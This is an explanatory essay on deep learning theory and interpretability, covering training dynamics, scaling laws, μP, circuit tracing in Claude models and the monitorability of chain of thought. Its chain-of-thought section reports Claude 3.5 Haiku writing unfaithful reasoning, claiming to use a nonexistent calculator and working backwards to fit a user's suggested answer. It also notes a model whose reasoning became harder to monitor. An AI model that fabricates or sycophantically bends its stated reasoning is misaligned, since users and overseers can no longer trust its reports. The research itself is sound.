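The compression bound certifies a network after training but doesn't explain why training produced a compressible network. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger models seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions. He suggests that good solutions occupy more of the parameter space in larger networks, and cites the guess-and-check results of Chiang and colleagues as support. Peleg and Hein's experiments and the theorem on wide matrix factorisations make that support weaker than he implies.

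Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that even if training does prefer simple solutions, we still need to explain why that preference helps. In the classical theory, a theorem connects a model class's low capacity to good generalisation, whatever the data. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model, which also depends on the language used to describe the model. Compression bounds are a partial exception, but they give a strong guarantee only if some model fits the data and has a short description in a language chosen beforehand. This condition is an assumption about the data, and calling the preference for simplicity "Occam's razor" doesn't justify it.

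In the thermometer example, the assumption is that all four thermometers measure the same temperature and their errors partly cancel, so small, nearly equal weights work well. If B, C and D had been clocks, gradient descent would still have produced small weights, but spreading weight over the clocks would have made the predictions worse. For photographs and text, nobody has yet stated the corresponding facts precisely enough to predict, before training, how well a network will generalise.

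## How much of training can theory predict?

Researchers can't yet predict generalisation from a dataset, but they can predict some other features of training, occasionally with great accuracy. Simon and colleagues regard these successes as the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. Gradients move a network's parameters during training, much as forces move objects in physics. Learning mechanics deals with summary quantities such as the loss, not individual parameters, and it aims to predict typical behaviour rather than provide worst-case guarantees.

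Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, much as a gas is easier to describe than a few dozen molecules. Simple formulas relate quantities such as loss and model size. Researchers have worked out how several hyperparameters should change together. Finally, networks with different designs often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This last evidence is the least settled, because how similar two networks look inside depends heavily on the measure used.

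### Why networks learn strong patterns first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear operations in between, such as replacing negative values with zero. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix that does the same thing, so the extra layers don't let the network compute anything new. But they change how it learns, because training adjusts the individual matrices rather than their product. The model y = abx is the smallest example.

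*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes. For example, if a network learns which features belong to which living things, one broad pattern separates animals from plants, and a narrower one separates birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength, s, which measures how much of the input-output correlation it accounts for. The network represents each pattern by a product u = ab, where a is a weight into the middle layer and b is a weight out of it. It has fully learned the pattern when u equals s.

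For the loss ½(s − ab)², the slope for a is −b(s − ab) and the slope for b is −a(s − ab). If a and b start equal and the steps are small, the product grows according to

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Growth is slow at first because u is close to zero, and slow again at the end because s − u is. The network has learned half the pattern at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), where u₀ is the starting value of u.

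If the network learns two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, starting from a value of 0.001 for each and using a step size of 0.01, it half-learns the stronger pattern after about 133 steps and the weaker one after about 345. At step 210 it has learned 99% of the first and 6% of the second. The loss plateaus, falls rapidly, plateaus again and falls again. The update rule stays the same throughout, so a sudden improvement in a network does not prove that it had a sudden cause.

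The exact solution holds only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with one another. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues simulated networks learning about 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a family tree. The formula closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights. It was also a reasonable approximation for a network with a nonlinear activation function, though they warned that this probably depended on the problem.

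The equation has had some success outside machine learning. According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce much of how infants' knowledge of categories develops, including the move from broad distinctions to narrow ones and some temporary false beliefs. The match is qualitative, and many kinds of learner might notice the difference between animals and plants before that between robins and canaries, so it is weaker evidence than the simulated learning curves.

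Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Some researchers think this helps them generalise, because noise in the data tends to appear as weak patterns, which the network learns late. But nobody has an equation like the one for u that covers a realistic nonlinear network.

### The edge of stability

The step size limit of 0.25 in the one-parameter example is 2/8, where 8 is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. For any bowl-shaped loss with curvature S, each step multiplies the error by 1 − S × (step size). The error shrinks only if this factor is above −1, which requires a step size below 2/S.

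With many parameters, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest curvature limits the step size. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, a step size of 0.11 multiplies the error at each step by 0.89 in the low-curvature direction but by −1.2 in the high-curvature one, so the whole run diverges. The largest curvature at the network's current parameters is called the sharpness. At a fixed step size η, gradient descent is stable only where the sharpness is below 2/η.

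Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training and found that it tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value. The natural assumption had been that it stays below 2/η when training succeeds. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, the loss rises on some steps but still falls in the long run. They found the same behavior in image classifiers of many designs and in a transformer trained on text.

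Changing the step size during training showed that it was limiting the sharpness. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness of one network climbed to about 200 and stayed there. When the researchers cut the step size to 2/300 partway through the run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300.

Keeping the sharpness below the limit would take many more training steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, ordinary gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, it finished in 329 steps. The classical guarantees depend on the sharpness staying below the limit, so they don't cover training at practical step sizes.

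The run doesn't diverge because the oscillation itself reduces the sharpness, as Alex Damian and colleagues found. A model with two adjustable numbers shows how. Its loss is ½sx², where x is the position across a valley and s is the curvature across it, which training can also change. The slope for s is ½x², which is positive whenever x is not at the bottom of the valley, so each step from there lowers s. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on s is 20. If s starts at 21 and x at 1, x changes sign at every step and grows in size to about 1.8 in ten steps. By then s has fallen just below 20, and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, other effects raise the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats.

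Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a way to predict training. They derived an equation for the optimiser's path averaged over the swings, which they call the central flow. It closely predicts the smoothed loss curves of several practical kinds of network over long runs. It separates the loss into a part that falls steadily and a part due to the swings, which explains how training makes progress while the measured loss jumps about. The method also works for RMSProp, a relative of Adam without the running average of gradients, and shows that RMSProp drifts towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps.

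This is probably the most accurate theory of training on realistic networks, but it applies only when every step uses all the data, and engineers almost never train that way. With mini-batches, larger steps and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness, but the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that anyone can calculate beforehand. Computing a central flow is feasible only for small networks, and it requires the network's actual loss and curvature along the way, so it can't replace training. Researchers also can't explain why the sharpness rises, except in special cases such as deep linear networks.

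### Scaling laws

The most useful predictions about large models came from measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that, as long as data and training time weren't the bottleneck, the loss followed a simple formula:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

Here N is the number of parameters, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a billion parameters should have a loss of about 2.38, and one with 10 billion about 1.99. This means the typical probability given to the right token rises from about 9% to 14%. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.84, so halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. A formula like this, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is called a power law.

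In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a revised formula that includes the number of training tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, because text is never fully predictable. The table gives the formula's predicted loss for several combinations of model size and amount of data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
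|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 2.39 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

The last two rows are real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, trained with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and did better. Kaplan's results had suggested that someone with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's results suggested multiplying both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' step-size schedules, which hadn't been matched to the length of each run.

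Both formulas fitted the runs they came from, but developers who followed the first one built models that were too large for their data. Anyone who extends a curve without knowing why it holds takes this risk. The second formula also changed when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, and the exponent for data rose from 0.28 to 0.37.

Theorists have several explanations for why the loss follows a power law. One assumes that text contains many separate regularities, and that the kth most useful one lowers the loss in proportion to 1/k¹⁺ᵅ. If a network ten times larger learns ten times as many regularities, the loss due to the rest falls by a factor of about 10ᵅ. With α at 0.34, that factor is 2.2, as in the second term of Hoffmann's formula. But the value of α is itself an assumption about text, so the argument explains why the curve is a power law but not how steep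 it is.

Other explanations are based on the number of dimensions along which the data vary, or on how networks pack many features into limited space. The architecture and optimiser may also affect the exponents. Simon and colleagues concede that no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic models, and they call doing so a decisive test for any future theory. Until a theory passes that test, developers have to measure the exponents by training a series of small models. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which tasks the finished model could do.

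### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Developers can afford only a few attempts at training a very large model, so they would like to choose its hyperparameters by experimenting on a small one, but this often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers whose hidden layers had between 256 and 8,192 units. The best step size changed roughly tenfold over this range, and the step size that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

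Widening the model y = abx shows why. Let it have n pairs of weights:

y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ)x

Under the standard recipe, each b starts with a size of about 1 and each a with a size of about 1/√n, with random signs, so the sum starts at about the same size for any width. The slope for each a is proportional to its partner b, so one step changes each a by c times its b, where c depends on the step size and the error. The sum then changes by c × (b₁² + … + bₙ²), which is about cn. If c is 0.01, the change is about 1 at width 100 and about 100 at width 10,000.

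Dividing the step size by n makes the sum change by about c at any width. But if c is 1 and n is 10,000, each a starts at about 0.01 and changes by only 0.0001, and the b's change by an even smaller proportion. In this situation, which researchers call the lazy regime, the output changes because thousands of tiny changes add up, while the middle layer computes almost the same features as before training.

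Lazy networks behave much like linear models with fixed features, so researchers can solve for the course of training and accurately predict the error on new data. The partial explanation of gated layers by Lyu and colleagues relies on this regime. But much of deep learning's success comes from networks learning new features, so theories of lazy networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs. These theories may be more realistic for fine-tuning, where some recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to the lazy regime.

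One can let the features change by starting each a at about 1/n, dividing its step size by n, and multiplying the step size for the b's by n. With a width of 10,000 and c at 1, each a now starts at about 0.0001 and changes by about as much, and each b starts at about 1 and changes by about 1. This is called the feature-learning, or rich, regime. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, provides such rules for every layer.

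Small networks show the same contrast. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights have to grow a lot, and they gather around the directions that the smaller network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move.

Under μP, the best step size for a network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Yang and colleagues then tuned a language model with 13 million parameters, copied the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million, and beat its published results. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings from a 40-million-parameter model, they beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the main training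 run. Published results aren't an ideal baseline because the developers may have had little chance to tune models that large, which is the problem the method addresses.

Some settings, such as weight decay and other forms of regularisation, don't transfer because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. Transfer across depth, batch size and length of training worked in experiments on transformers, but the theory covers only width, and strictly only infinite width. Later studies have only begun to explain why the best settings should already be stable at the widths people use.

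Many theorists suspect that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid of cells. Simon and colleagues call this the discretisation hypothesis. The μP experiments fit the hypothesis, because at a fixed step size wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones throughout training, although with the standard recipe they sometimes did worse. The hypothesis would be false if someone found a general benefit of finite size that no infinite network could match.

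### What has changed practice

Scaling laws have clearly changed how companies spend their computing budgets, but they are the result to which theory has contributed least. Simon is a fellow at Imbue, a company that supported the research. In an interview it published, he said that large laboratories have big teams measuring how each hyperparameter should change with the others. When one of these measurements gives a simple exponent, theorists can often find a reason for it.

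Simon also said that developers used μP a great deal "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling up models. Companies rarely publish such details, and he has an interest in the theory's success, so his account is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Theory has helped with batch size too. Engineers already had a rule of thumb for plain gradient descent with mini-batches: if the batch is four times larger, the step size should be four times larger and training should take a quarter as many steps. Theorists explained the rule by treating the noise from mini-batches as a random force. For optimisers such as Adam, a similar argument implies that the step size should grow with the square root of the batch size, so it should only double when the batch is four times larger.

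Muon is the best candidate for an optimiser that theory suggested, and Simon and colleagues include it in a short list of theoretically motivated methods. Suppose the gradient of a matrix has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A plain gradient step changes the matrix a hundred times as much in the first direction as in the second. If we limit how much the matrix's output may change for any input of a fixed size, the step that reduces the loss fastest moves equally far in both directions. Muon approximates this step.

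But the argument for that limit doesn't prove that Muon will train a language model faster than AdamW. Developers adopted Muon because it did well in their tests. Simon and colleagues say it is an open question why Adam and Muon consistently beat simpler methods on large language models.

Work on deep linear networks and the edge of stability has had less direct influence. It has mostly corrected how researchers think about training, for instance by showing that the loss can rise even when the step size is not too large.

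### Is the project worth pursuing?

One objection Simon and colleagues answer is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and fast, and that far more researchers now work on the problem. Major sciences have also taken decades to develop. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they would apply equally well if the eventual theory were much narrower than the one Simon and colleagues hope for.

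Another objection is that the systems that theorists understand are far too simple to tell us about a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of small pieces can be useful before then. For example, researchers used the transfer of step sizes to tune GPT-3 without needing to know how it answers questions.

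Critics also say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of gradients and curvature is too far removed from it. Simon and colleagues reply by adding psychology to their comparison with physics and biology, as the counterpart to studying a model's abilities and goals. They expect all three levels of study to be necessary. The comparison is fair, but they concede a lot to the critics by making it, because physics limits what an animal can do but is a poor way to predict what it will do next.

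They give two replies to the suggestion that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. The first is that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and the second is that people who have to oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. The second reply is stronger because it holds no matter who or what discovers the theory.

In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on LessWrong, a sympathetic reviewer thinks Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, most learning mechanics so far has explained facts people already knew. Engineers the reviewer spoke to said that academic theories of this kind hadn't helped them with large language models. The reviewer also points out that learning mechanics isn't meant to find the algorithm a particular network has learned.

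This is a fair description of the work on deep linear networks and the edge of stability. μP is different, because Yang and colleagues derived how the step sizes should change with width and then found that the best setting held at 64 times the width. The reviewer accepts μP as the main exception but says researchers could have found such rules by experiment or from a toy model. That is a stronger argument against the need for elaborate mathematics than against theory, since a calculation with a toy model is also theory.

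In the comments, another reader concludes instead from the same record that the missing complexity is probably in the data, because theories of the learning process are now sophisticated and still explain little about frontier models. The reader compares this with materials, where almost anything behaves like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules are like, but where a metal bar breaks depends on the details of that bar.

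The reviewer replies that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that data matter, and that the failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another to succeed. The learner matters too, since some systems can't generalise from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want a theory that covers both the data and the learner.

The results so far support the commenter's view of where the hardest gap lies. The equation for deep linear networks predicts how quickly a network will learn a pattern of strength s, but s has to come from the data. The explanation of scaling laws by a list of regularities also requires a value from the data, α. Researchers can calculate these numbers for a toy dataset, but for the text of the internet they can estimate α only by training models and measuring the loss.

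## How much of a trained network's reasoning can be read?

Even with a complete theory of training, we might not know which algorithm a particular network had learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have explained nearly everything that a few very small networks do, but only fragments of what large language models do.

### How researchers look for a mechanism

Researchers start by finding features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can name. They then trace how the features affect one another and propose a mechanism. To test it, they change a feature and check whether the output changes as expected.

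In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They proposed that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap shouldn't have worked if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

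Features are hard to find because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so neither neuron stands for a single concept. Multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching entry in a concept's pattern and adding the products gives a score for that concept. If only the first concept is present, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the right concept gets a positive score. The scheme works well as long as few concepts are present at once.

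To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, also by gradient descent. It learns to reproduce either the first network's activity or the output of its layers from a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

### A small network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113, or 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest for thousands more steps. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

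The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle of 360° × k × a/113, for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 and full turns ignored, 70 becomes about 242° and 60 becomes about 156°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

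cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are about 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38°. The number 17 also has an angle of 38°, because 130 is 17 plus 113, and adding 113 adds only full turns to the angle.

To choose an answer, the network compares this angle with the angle C of every possible answer:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

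This is 1 when the angles match, as they do for 17. But with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for all five values of k. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5, while 25 would score only about 1.4, mainly because with k = 35 the angle for 25 points almost the opposite way.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each k, almost exactly reproduced the matrix that turns the neurons' activity into scores for the answers. A formula with a single k described most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

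The researchers also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could watch it form. They repeatedly measured how well the network did on its training data with the five frequencies removed. From about step 1,400 it did worse and worse, which means it was coming to rely on rotation. Its ordinary loss on training and unseen pairs meanwhile stayed flat. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came only after step 9,400, when weight decay was removing the memorised answers, which required larger weights. The researchers could explain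 the jump in performance by a gradual change underneath, but they couldn't have predicted when it would come.

### Do other networks use the same method?

If every network that adds used rotation, researchers would have to solve the problem only once. The method does recur. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes earlier evidence that networks without attention can add without using these identities. Other researchers found that changing the hyperparameters could produce a different mechanism for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these mechanisms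 are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, researchers may be able to reuse the general idea, but they still have to check the details in each network.

Multiplication modulo a prime seemed harder to interpret, because networks that learned it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers analyzed the networks. They had looked for patterns that repeat as a number increases by one, which suits addition. For multiplication, they needed to put the numbers in a different order.

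Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add two and three and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the same as 12 − 7. With the numbers in this order, the network's activity is simple again, and it multiplies by adding positions on a circle. A network that looks unreadable may therefore have a short description that people have missed, but finding it may require knowing a lot about the task.

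### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku has no such clean division between tasks. To trace its calculations, Lindsey and colleagues used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features substitute for the original's feedforward layers. For a given prompt, they graphed which features affected which, then removed the parts that made little difference.

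Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. In the approximate route, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "a sum near 92". The other route uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to one for sums ending in 5, as if the model had memorised the addition table for single digits. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

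When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They also traced how it produced the answer in this conversation and found the same two routes as before. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its method, and the researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add through whatever mechanism backpropagation produced.

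The same features also work outside arithmetic problems. The one for adding a 6 and a 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature represents a step in a calculation and not just the appearance of a sum.

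### What the tracing misses

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In half the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyme the model had planned before starting the line. They can't tell whether the model did no such planning in the other half or their features missed it.

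The replacement model also doesn't fully match the original. To make up the difference, the researchers add "error nodes" to each graph, which contribute to the answer but which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph can show what an attention head passed on but not why it attended to a particular token. In a later post on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic added a partial method for tracing why heads attend to particular tokens.

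More seriously, the replacement model might produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Some of these tests can't fail, because the procedure fixes the activity in earlier layers at the predicted values. They rightly rely most on changes in the model's actual output.

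Other groups have taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations.

### Words the model hasn't written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a way to read intermediate steps with fewer resources. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for internal activity that makes the model more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later.

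The Jacobian lens uses backpropagation to find how each internal value affects the model's later output, rather than how each parameter affects the loss, and averages these effects over 1,000 passages. The averages give every word in the vocabulary a set of slopes at each layer. Suppose a layer has two internal values, 2 and 1, and the slopes are 0.5 and 0.1 for "spider" and 0.1 and 0.4 for "ant". The score for "spider" is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1, and the score for "ant" is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so "spider" ranks higher.

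When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared near the top of the list in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activity for "spider" with that for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

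The activity for "spider" might already have contained the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of a hidden step. To check, the researchers compared the animal swap with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it finds the number of legs.

Some of what the model does doesn't depend on these words. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the activity for "Spanish" with that for "French" while it read the question.

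| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | yes | yes |

The model could therefore write Spanish without using the activity that let it name the language. Counting characters gave a similar result. When the model only had to break a line in the right place, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the counts had no effect on the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. Anyone using only this lens would have missed the counting mechanism found with other methods in the earlier line-break study.

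The activity that the lens can read makes up less than 10% of the total variation in the layers where the lens works best, but in questions with a hidden step, this small part had most of the effect on the answer. Changing only the readable part of a concept redirected the answer in 61% of trials, while changing the rest did so in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the readable part.

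### Is it a "global workspace"?

Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with global workspace theory, in which information becomes available to consciousness when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. They claim only that the model has some of the same functions, such as making information available for report and for different kinds of reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and acknowledge that a transformer lacks the looping connections the theory relies on.

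The evidence for broadcasting is mixed. The same kind of swap, such as France for China, gave the expected answer to questions about capitals, languages and so on in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The swaps worked well for countries and badly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may represent those concepts in a form the lens can't read.

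Anthropic invited outside comments, including one from Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful scrutiny, but it doesn't independently repeat the experiments. An outside explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

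The lens gives a list of single words, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will involve the readable activity, and they don't claim that every sophisticated plan would have to appear in that activity.

### Why some researchers have lowered their aims

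Many of these problems were already known. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues reviewed the field and found no agreed definition of a feature and no reliable way to divide a network into meaningful parts. They also warned that a label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can misdescribe what the feature does on other texts.

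The unexplained error in large models can be substantial. In 2024 OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds features in another network's activity, on GPT-4. The autoencoder had 16 million features, but when OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. An explanation that leaves out that much may leave out the abilities that make the model interesting.

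In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested whether the autoencoders' features helped to detect harmful requests, including kinds that weren't in the training data. A linear probe did better. A probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal values, trained on labelled examples, and it works without first decomposing the network.

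The result covered one tool and a few tasks, and Anthropic published its addition study in the same month. One reader wrote in a LessWrong discussion of that work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, "DeepMind says boo SAEs, now Anthropic says yay SAEs!" A probe is a sensible choice for someone who already knows what to look for, but it would not have revealed that Claude adds by two routes, because nobody would have known to train a probe for them.

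In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They no longer aimed to reverse engineer whole networks, because they had found progress towards complete explanations disappointing. They proposed instead to start from a practical problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first. Without such a task, they couldn't easily tell whether a plausible finding was useful. Nanda's change of mind carries some weight because he had reverse engineered the modular addition network himself. Other researchers still pursue fuller explanations, for instance by training networks that are easier to read.

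### Reading the chain of thought

Anyone can read a reasoning model's chain of thought without special tools, and it can cover a whole problem instead of one token. But the model has learned to produce this text, and the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Claude, for example, gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59.

Claude gave that account after it had answered, so the account couldn't have affected the sum, but a chain of thought comes before the answer, and later forward passes can use what it contains. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that later passes do use it. When they suppressed the activity that the lens reads, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at answering school mathematics problems directly, but its performance held up considerably better when it wrote out its steps. The text apparently held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had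 to keep in its internal activity.

The steps a model writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the root, and its internal activity showed that it did. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

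In the third case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

The researchers could also detect this without looking inside the model. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In the square root problem, the model gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Changing a prompt this way is a simple check on a chain of thought, but it works only if someone suspects what might be influencing the model.

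How much people can learn from these chains may also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

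## Does the gap make AI less safe, and is it widening?

When developers can't read most of a model's reasoning, they have to judge its safety mainly by its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes advanced AI unacceptably dangerous. Their critics think careful training and testing can make a system safe enough even if nobody can explain how it works.

### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they grant that engineers know a lot about training, but think those engineers know very little about how the finished AI works. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some engineers are indignant when they hear that nobody understands AI because they take it to mean that nobody understands training.

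When a company wants its AI to do something new, gradient descent finds parameters that mostly work, but no engineer chose how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "trial and error", which understates how much backpropagation guides the search. Even with that guidance, engineers know how the system behaves in the cases they have tested, but not how it will behave in others.

A small model shows the problem. Suppose it computes

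y = wx + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

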